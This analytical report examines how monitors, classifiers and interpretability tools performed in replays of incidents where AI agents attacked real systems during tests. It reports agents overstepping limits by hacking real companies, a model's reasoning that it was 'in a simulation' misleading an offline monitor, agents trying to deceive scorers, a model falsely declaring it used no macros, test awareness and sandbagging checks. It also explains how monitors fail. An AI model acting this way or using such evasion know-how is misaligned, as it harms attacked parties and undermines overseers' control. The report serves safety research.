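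Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless a rule already allows it. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the system prompts the user to decide what to do.

Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. When Anthropic restarted the models after a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to reconnaissance. The research model rarely continued after a block, but auto mode would have blocked so few of its actions that Anthropic doesn't think it would have reliably prevented the harm.

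The rule about three denials makes the gap between 7% and the other two rates even wider. If each action has the same independent chance $p$ of a denial, the average number of actions before three denials in a row is

$$\frac{1-p^3}{p^3(1-p)}$$

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. The last figure is likely too high, because real denials probably come in clusters. Even so, the user might well have heard nothing until the attack was over.

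Anthropic thinks the rate was so low because the research model's transcript looked unusually like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking game in which players retrieve a hidden piece of text. Under auto mode's instructions, the classifier should not block the intended work in such games. So auto mode missed most of a real attack, while the cyber classifiers, which have no such exemption, flagged legitimate practice. To do better, a monitor needs information about which machines the agent is allowed to attack, and none of the prompts in these incidents specified that. Anthropic now asks outside testers to list the permitted targets in every prompt and give the monitor the same list.

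In the **offline monitor**, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript and a second stage filters its flags. Anthropic designed this monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it is also supposed to catch extreme recklessness.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
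| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident flagged; rate not given |
| Offline monitor, without the model's reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

### How the reasoning misled the offline monitor

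Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In a simulation, a malicious software package harms nobody, and the offline monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The evidence that the systems were real had been in the transcript all along. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the preceding transcript, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A monitor that is a language model seems to share the agent's weakness of letting a long run of confident reasoning affect how it interprets the next piece of evidence, whether or not the agent believed what it wrote.

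By contrast, once the research model realised that its target was real, it wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had caused, and the monitor flagged that admission. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because, as Anthropic suggests, the commands and results alone did not make it clear that anyone had been harmed. A login to a practice server looks much like a login to a stranger's server. If the model had not noticed its mistake, or had not written about it, the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

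One remedy is to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either run flags something. Based on these results, that would have flagged all three incidents, but it would cost roughly twice as much and produce more false alarms. Anthropic has said only that it will make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it runs an additional classifier on internal use, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

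Even a 1% flag rate might look like enough to catch Mythos 5. If an agent takes 300 actions and each has a 1% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident, presumably because people wouldn't notice an isolated flag. There is good reason not to act on every flag, since if the monitor wrongly flagged just 0.1% of ordinary actions, about 26% of innocent 300-action sessions would contain at least one. Catching a bad session therefore depends on how far it stands out from ordinary ones, but Anthropic's assessment doesn't include the offline monitor's flag rate on ordinary sessions.

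### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack makes the boldest replay claim. The company writes that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have caught the "initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

This claim is plausible, because OpenAI found that the agents reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and that their attempts to tamper with outputs, at least the ones it observed, had not affected the logs its monitors read. But OpenAI makes the claim in one sentence, without identifying the activity that would have triggered the page or saying how often the same monitor raises false alarms, so it is little more than an assertion.

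A page on July 9 or 10 would also have come later than the warnings OpenAI received. Its security tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and the on-call staff let the test continue. Better detection would have helped only if the staff had responded differently the next time.

OpenAI also tested the safeguards that it uses in its products:

- **Cyber filters.** These would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. As with Anthropic's classifiers, that would have stopped the legitimate test too.
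- **Automatic review.** In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review any command that needs special permission, then block it or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI tried. OpenAI does not report exact rates or the number of false alarms.
- **Production prompts.** Codex's standing instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. OpenAI built a new evaluation to measure how often models attack systems outside their task. With Codex's prompt and surrounding software, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research.

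The last result comes from new test runs rather than a replay, and it tests a prompt rather than a monitor. It may still be the most useful of the three findings, because adding a prompt takes almost no effort. But even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, and OpenAI's wording, that the rate "can drop" this far, suggests a best case. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so 1% would still be seven, and one agent had been enough to find the exposed credentials and post them for the others. However, the agents encouraged one another through the message board, so an attack by only seven might have died out.

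### The monitors built since July

Before the break-ins, neither company monitored its tests as closely as its other high-risk work. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its coverage was weakest for tests run by outside partners.

Anthropic's main addition is a blocking monitor for tests. It looks for agents that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task improves on auto mode, which would have let Mythos 5 keep trying. Anthropic reports that the new monitor "reliably" catches the behaviour in the incidents, but gives no detection rate.

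Anthropic also uses a version of this monitor in training. It says it modified that version to avoid rewarding models for evading it, but it doesn't explain how.

In the new monitoring system OpenAI described in August, activation probes score every token the model produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated reviewers. These reviewers check the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

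If the reviewers find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are then expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule might have changed the outcome in June. The responders had confirmed that the scanning was real and traced it to the agents, so they could hardly have called the alert false. The new rule would have required them to pause the test, but in June they only had to decide whether stopping was necessary. The time limits are also short enough to matter, since the agents took most of 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server process to administrator access, and on July 19 OpenAI took five and a half hours to start shutting down its tests after an alert.

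The monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates an overhead of roughly 20%, or one extra processor for every five, though it varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic's latest filter for dangerous requests adds less than 1%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's filter checks exchanges for a few forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's reviewers may have to follow an agent through many hours of work.

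In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all training by reinforcement and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra it covered every use with tools. OpenAI's November update, *Managing frontier AI risk*, goes further. According to EconoTimes' summary:

- OpenAI now monitors most internal and external use of its models, including all internal use that involves tools.
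- If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, so nobody has to make a decision first.
- Control Room, the central stop system, also halts the output of frontier research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable.
- Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of its test environments.
- Before employees can use a new model, OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect that model's unsafe actions.

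OpenAI's monitoring has also caught a failure in real use. EconoTimes reports that monitors detected the research model that exploited a configuration error to reach the internet in September, and that this detection led to the 11-day pause. It was the first signal of the September incident, and it is better evidence than any of the replays because nobody had seen this failure before. The public account doesn't identify which stage raised the alarm, so the catch is classed as a filter catch in the narrow count and as "unknown" in the wide one. The account also omits how long the model had been online.

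### The advantage of hindsight

Anthropic built its new blocking monitor in response to these incidents and then tested it on them, so a good result was almost guaranteed. OpenAI also writes that it improved its reviews' ability to find this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". The test of the cyber classifiers and auto mode was fairer, since Anthropic had designed them for other purposes. But some of the versions Anthropic tested were not available at the time. Fable 5.1's classifiers, for example, came out in September, after all the break-ins.

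The cyber classifiers are the clearest example of a replay result that is accurate but not very useful. They reacted to the instructions for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs of such exercises, six of which belonged to the three main incidents. If the classifiers had reacted the same way every time, they would have stopped all of these runs, and Anthropic would have learned nothing about its models' hacking abilities. The company leaves both the cyber classifiers and auto mode out of its cyber tests because they flag too much. The replay results are therefore much better evidence about a customer who tries to use Claude for a similar attack than about the tests in which the break-ins happened.

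A better test would fix the monitor's design and threshold, then run it on incidents its developers had not studied, mixed with ordinary sessions. There may be plenty of incidents to use. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped from test environments. OpenAI's October account of its monitoring describes red-teaming, audits of current internal traffic, and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are especially valuable because they can reveal false alarms and misses in work that nobody selected for being dramatic.

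Replays also leave out the people who receive the alerts. Anthropic's experience with its training tasks suggests this omission is serious. Its automated monitors flagged some tasks as flawed, for instance because a model could earn rewards by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's 30-minute rule pushes staff towards caution, but if most pages are false alarms, people under pressure to finish a training run will be tempted to dismiss them quickly.

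### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Most of these monitors depend at least partly on what the model writes. In an earlier post on how far models can control their written reasoning, OpenAI called that reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why written reasoning was so informative. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of reasoning in sequence before it has to write something down and read it back. At least some of the reasoning for a long and difficult plan therefore has to appear in the text.

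Astra weakens this constraint. Fortune (2026) reports that part of the model uses recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, which runs information through the same layers several times. If a 60-layer model runs 20 of its layers four times each, it can do 120 steps in sequence before it writes the next token. This makes the model more efficient, but some of its reasoning no longer appears in writing.

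OpenAI's tests before release found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra also did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths on a "full-context" measure. The name suggests that a full-context monitor has the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, in which case the actions did not make up for what was missing from the text. Gizmodo reports that in one evaluation Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately when it was just told that a monitor was present.

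In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra showed an ability to evade monitors largely in tests that instructed it to do so. The company found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and concluded that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, though that comparison depends partly on detecting the violations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

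*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to find how long a task can be, in the time a person would need, before Astra's success rate without written reasoning falls to 50%. The first estimate was 150 minutes. Adding made-up longer tasks to the data reduced it to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour, and leaving out benchmarks on which Astra's performance did not vary reduced it to about 9 minutes. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would surely take a person much longer than any of these estimates, so Astra would probably still have to write down parts of the plan. But a single bad decision, such as ignoring a sign that a target is real, needs far less reasoning than a whole break-in.

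Training could make written reasoning even less reliable. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which may teach models to hide their reasoning. The company has since added technical measures to reduce the risk.

Developers can rely more on actions, but in the replay of the research model's break-in without the model's admission, Anthropic's monitor flagged nothing. Network records would have been more useful than either the reasoning or the commands, because a connection to any machine outside the permitted list is suspicious whatever the agent writes about it. Checking connections works for a sealed test with a short list of targets, but much less well for an agent that needs the open internet to do its job.

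Activation probes are the other alternative, since they can score Astra's internal state even when it writes nothing. In OpenAI's system, however, a probe only triggers further review. The later reviewers examine actions and whatever reasoning is available, and a score alone gives them little evidence against a plausible explanation. They could therefore dismiss a correct flag if the text looks innocent, much as Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

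## What looking inside models has found

The transcript alone can't show whether Mythos 5 believed its claim that it was in a simulation. If the model was honestly mistaken, it needs clearer information about its surroundings. If it had registered that the internet was real and wrote otherwise, it needs different training, and no monitor should rely on its reasoning. Anthropic therefore also examined the model's activations, using tools it had already used in pre-release audits. Anthropic built several of these tools and has a stake in showing that they work, but it has also published a fair number of disappointing results.

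### How the tools work

A **sparse autoencoder** takes in activations from one layer of a model and describes each as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary it has learned. It approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. The features come without names. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to write, and they often leave this job to a language model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the test report for a model released in September 2025, describes a feature that was strong on false statements and invented terms and promoted words such as "fake" and "suspicious".

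Feature labels can mislead, even when they sound damning. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists features called "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found a "fraud/deception" feature that was active while the model helped someone practise for a call-centre job. The model may have been checking whether the role-play was deceptive, or it may just associate role-play with deception. A sparse autoencoder can also lack a feature for the concept that matters, especially if that concept was rare in its training text.

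A **natural language autoencoder** takes in one activation and produces a few short paragraphs of ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy writes an explanation of the activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

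$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The versions for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the explanations carry much but not all of the information in an activation.

An explanation can score well without being true. To keep the explanations readable, the researchers first trained the tool on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model reading the passage would be "thinking about". Some of that guesswork may remain in the finished tool. The explanations also contain false details at a substantial rate, and further training does not reduce it. When the tool explained activations from a rhyme about a rabbit, it cited a line about a white jacket that is not in the text. The explanations get broad themes right more often than details,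 and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be right. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believed.

The tool also needs a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token passage would take 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. Mythos 5's attack took about 1,900 actions. Investigators can use the tool on passages they already suspect, but not to watch everything a model does.

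**Steering** changes the activations and yields a change in behaviour. Researchers choose a direction $v$, such as the difference between a model's activations when a prompt describes a test and when it describes a normal conversation. They then add or subtract it while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour, that direction probably plays some part in producing the behaviour. Neither autoencoder can show this by itself. In one toy test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its standing instructions promised a reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the tool's explanations, turned the edit into a steering direction, and got many more odd numbers. But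 the original behaviour was brittle, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

Steering a model strongly in any direction can damage its judgement, and a direction may combine two concepts, such as "this is a test" and "behave well". Careful researchers therefore repeat the steering with random directions, which is better at ruling out general damage than at ruling out combined concepts.

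### What Mythos 5's activations showed

Most of what Anthropic learned about Mythos 5 came from experiments that did not involve its activations. The fresh copies that were better at identifying real systems rated 79% of the command results as likely to have come from a real system. During the attack, however, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

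Anthropic also edited the transcript and restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the malicious package. With stronger evidence that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence. When Anthropic added a line stating plainly that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan in every run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

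These results could mean that the model concealed information or that it simply continued what it was doing. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last in the model's context, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Activations might help distinguish the two explanations. Besides the natural language autoencoder, Anthropic used a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

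| Material from Mythos 5 | Signal in the activations | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences describing the environment as simulated | Resemblance to activations before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Actions for which its reasoning called the environment simulated | Explanation indicating "this is real" | 44 of 234 (19%) | None reported |
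| Later answers calling its actions harmless and its environment simulated | Stable signs of rationalisation | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None reported |

For the last row, Anthropic generated five explanations of each answer and counted the answer only if at least three of them contained ten or more tokens with signs of rationalisation. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout run by Stripe, a payments company, and entered a test card number, but the tool's explanation for the same point described a real Stripe page.

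Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right, because each signal has an innocent reading:

- **Uncertainty.** The difference is only 3.4 percentage points, and a model can be uncertain about many things in the middle of an attack, including whether its next command will work.
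- **"This is real".** The checkout page was in fact real, so the activations presumably encoded a genuine-looking page whatever the model had concluded about it. To interpret the 19%, one would need to know how often the tool reports "real" when a model is looking at a convincing fake.
- **Rationalisation.** Anthropic itself points out that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and would probably have continued its attack afterwards. An explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text.

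Anthropic did make a comparison for the internal research model that broke into another company's application. Asked whether it would continue if its target were certainly real, this model said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on anyway in 210 of them. Ten of those 210 showed stable signs of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were the other 15 answers, the comparison proves very little, because the chance of finding nothing would be

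$$\left(1-\frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

even if rationalisation were just as common there.

A plain question produced evidence at least as good as the evidence from activations. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than results from activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting text. This preference is awkward when the question is whether the model was being honest, but it is probably correct because the tools for interpreting activations are so unreliable.

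### What audits found before release

Research on model internals has helped most with the problem of test awareness. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would with a customer. When Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 100 prompts meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of its replies mentioned that the situation looked like a test.

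Anthropic compared the finished model with an earlier stage of its training. On several tests of this kind, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most. On the 100 tempting prompts, this was true before the model had written anything. Researchers then subtracted 14 directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. Each subtraction reduced mentions of testing. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1% and 5% for others, and reached 8% to 9% at most. Ten random directions produced no misbehaviour.

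So the model got a perfect score partly because it recognised the test. The 8% to 9% is the worst result from 14 attempts, so it shouldn't be read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. It was also lower than the rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time without any steering. On a test about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, it stayed at zero. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better than Sonnet 4, in addition to being more able to recognise tests.

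Readers of Sonnet 4.5's replies could see that it often recognised tests, but not how much its good behaviour depended on this. In one scenario, the model refused to delete files that incriminated it and did not mention a test. After researchers suppressed a direction in its activations associated with testing, it deleted the files.

#### Changes to training

After these findings, Anthropic removed some types of data and exercises from the training of its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, because it suspected they made test awareness worse. These included scenarios similar to its own tests. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the final version did so about as much. Steering against test awareness changed its behaviour less than before, and steering in random directions produced some of the same changes. Anthropic concluded that it had partly succeeded.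 This is the clearest case of evidence from a model's internals influencing a training decision, although Sonnet 4.5's written output also suggested the problem and might have been enough to prompt the change.

Another finding led researchers to a specific fault in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one example, where the user's message mentioned vodka, explanations from the natural language autoencoder mentioned Russian before the vodka came up and long before the model wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The explanations suggested where to look for the cause, though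 noticing the Russian required no special tool. The researchers don't say what Anthropic did with the faulty examples.

#### Telling mistakes from deception

Examining a model's internals can also weaken a suspicion of deception. In another test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could be a sign of deception. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces how much each feature contributes to an output, supported the account of how the model reached its answer.

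A similar check of Claude Mythos Preview found what looked like worse behavior. The instructions for a training task forbade macros (small automated scripts), but the model used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. Explanations of its activations described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing to that effect. A reviewer could have spotted the broken rule and the false declaration from the program alone, but the activations added evidence about the motive.

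#### Test awareness that the model never mentioned

The best case for using internals as an early warning comes from tests in which the model's words contained no warning. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies and flagged the reply if the explanation of the model's internal state at any of them referred to an evaluation. They found signs of test awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, though the model's output there never mentioned any suspicion of being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

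The method passed some checks. Its readings rose and fell when researchers steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and they fell or stayed the same when researchers rewrote the questions to look more natural. But on a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool found less awareness than the model expressed openly. The fifty tokens it sampled are a small part of a reply that runs to thousands, but it found no sign of awareness even in tokens right next to the model's open statements. A high reading is therefore a reason to distrust a test result, but the tool misses too much for a low reading to be a good reason to trust one.

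Anthropic has also looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability. It steered Opus 4.5 against test awareness and against refusal during a test of practical biology knowledge, and the scores did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if Anthropic had first shown that the same steering could recover the hidden ability of a model known to be underperforming on that test.

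None of these findings is known to have delayed or prevented a release. Anthropic reported that by Claude Sonnet 5, the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. It described this as a trend to watch closely, though it saw only modest effects on behaviour.

### Why the audits did not warn of the break-ins

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, according to its system card. The card also says that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them. Even so, Anthropic's launch announcement described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

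In September, after studying the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". So the audits had found the right kind of problem but underestimated its severity, mainly because tools for reading activations can only be used in situations that somebody has created. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

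Anthropic built such a test afterwards, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that its automated tester actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes these rates too high, and it designed the test with hindsight. But the difference between the models is so large that a test like this would almost certainly have raised concern before the launch, without anyone examining the model's activations.

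Ordinary tests had also shown a smaller warning sign. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but trained only the first with exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still hasn't definitively identified the root cause, but this comparison is a better lead than anything it found in the activations.

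The break-ins also changed Anthropic's view of the danger more than the audits did. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing the recent disclosures.

### Looking for a planted motive

In a real audit, the auditors don't know what there is to find, so finding nothing is hard to interpret. Anthropic avoided this problem in March 2025 by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden objective.

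Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring answers lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in the scoring, rather than just list the habits.

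In earlier automated audits, an AI agent could identify a model's planted motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents used to plant it, but failed with one trained without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data. That is a serious limitation, because the training data behind a real model's motive may be very rare or may not exist in any recognisable form.

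Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time they trained both kinds of autoencoder only on general text and varied what the auditor could use.

| Auditor's access to training data | Without the natural language autoencoder | With it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
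| The early training documents only, including the invented study | Searching the documents worked well | No benefit |
| All training data | Lower success rate | Higher success rate |

Without training data, access to internals made the auditor at least four times as likely to win. It still failed more than 85% of the time. Running more audits helps less than one might expect. If each had an independent 13% chance of success, ten of them would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, since

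$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$$

but the investigator would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need some other way to pick out the right one.

The set-up also favoured the natural language autoencoder in some ways. Its two halves started as copies of the altered model, so they already contained some information about the invented study. The researchers also placed it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also broadened the grading rule to credit evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it makes the new results harder to compare with the old ones.

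Plain searching was hard to beat when the auditor looked in the right place. Auditors with only the early documents did better than those with all the training data, who spent most of their time on the later stages and missed the invented study. The natural language autoencoder did little to help auditors find more of the odd habits, but it connected a habit the auditor had already noticed to the idea of reward-model bias.

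### First signals, stops and explanations

The table lists the main real findings. It excludes the planted motive because that was a staged test. The first six findings come from testing or training before release, and the last two are break-ins that happened during tests.

| Case | First signal | What internals added | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests | The model's own words | Evidence that this affected its behaviour | Anthropic changed the training of Opus 4.5 |
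| Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it | Internals | A rough measure of how often | Researchers planned similar checks for later models |
| Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language | Visible replies | A hypothesis about the cause | Researchers found faulty training data |
| Opus 4.6 ignored its calculator | Automated behavioural test | Evidence against planned deception | Nothing reported |
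| Mythos Preview hid its use of a macro | Unknown | Evidence of a motive | Nothing reported |
| Mythos 5 acted recklessly in tests | Behavioural tests | Evidence that it was aware of breaking rules | Anthropic released the model |
| Mythos 5 break-in | PyPI's checks; for Anthropic, a transcript review | Weak evidence of unspoken doubt and rationalisation | Anthropic revised its explanation, mostly because of other experiments |
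| Research model's break-in | Transcript review | Weak evidence of rationalisation | Anthropic revised its explanation, mostly because of other experiments |

Looking inside the model clearly gave the first signal in one of the eight cases, the unspoken test awareness of Opus 4.6, and may have done so for Mythos Preview. It did not stop the behaviour in any of the eight. In the other cases it helped to explain behaviour that people or programs had already detected, most usefully for Sonnet 4.5's test scores and Opus 4.6's language switching. Anthropic's assessment reports no findings from activations for the other two break-ins it covers, by Claude Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6. The eight cases do not include activation probes in production filters.

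## Adding up the record and allowing for what is missing

Anthropic's researchers published those eight cases because they had findings to report about the models' internals. A fair comparison with other safeguards has to include every case in one table, regardless of what caught it.

The table has 85 cases, 67 from customer use and 18 from testing, training or internal use. It leaves out red-team results and replay tests, because a single red-team exercise with 198,000 attempts would far outnumber all the other cases. It also leaves out cases with too little detail to code.

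| Case (number, if more than one) | Setting | First signal | Stopping layer | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile replies | Customer | Users and journalists | Usage limit | Long chats (estimated) | Company post; press |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Customer | Expert testers | OpenAI staff | Training review (estimated) | Detailed post-mortem |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Customer | Users | xAI staff | Old instructions (estimated) | Company statement; press |
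| Grok's sexualised images | Customer | Users | Filter on X; none in private use | None | Outside counts and tests |
| Adam Raine | Customer | Automated flags (alleged) | None | Safety training weakened (estimated) | Disputed court filings |
| Tumbler Ridge | Customer | Automated flag | None | Referral threshold; missed second account | Company's admissions |
| Chikungunya application | Customer | Filter | Filter | Account records | Threat report |
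| Anthropic's other September 2026 cases (43) | Customer | Outsiders 2; unknown 41 | Account bans in most | Logs and account records | Threat report |
| Anthropic's August 2025 cases (10) | Customer | Staff 2; outsiders 2; account check 1; Clio 1; unknown 4 | Account bans in most; account check 1; unknown 1 | Logs and account records | Threat report |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Customer | Unknown | Account bans | Logs and account records | Threat report |
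| OpenAI's scam and influence cases (6) | Customer | Outsider 1; unknown 5 | Account bans | Logs and account records | Company reports; press |
| OpenAI: Artifactory takeover | Training and testing | OpenAI team | OpenAI staff | Impossible tasks; rewards for probing | Detailed post-mortem |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Testing | Hugging Face's software | Hugging Face staff | Agents studying the scorer (estimated) | Post-mortems; outside investigation |
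| OpenAI: attack on itself | Testing | Security alert | OpenAI staff | Unknown | Detailed post-mortem |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | Testing | Transcript search | Unknown | Not yet studied in depth | Company report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 break-in | Testing | Transcript search | Unknown | Assumed the target was permitted (estimated) | Detailed post-mortem |
| Claude Mythos 5 break-in | Testing | PyPI's checks | Session time limit | Biased reasoning (estimated); weak support from internals | Detailed post-mortem |
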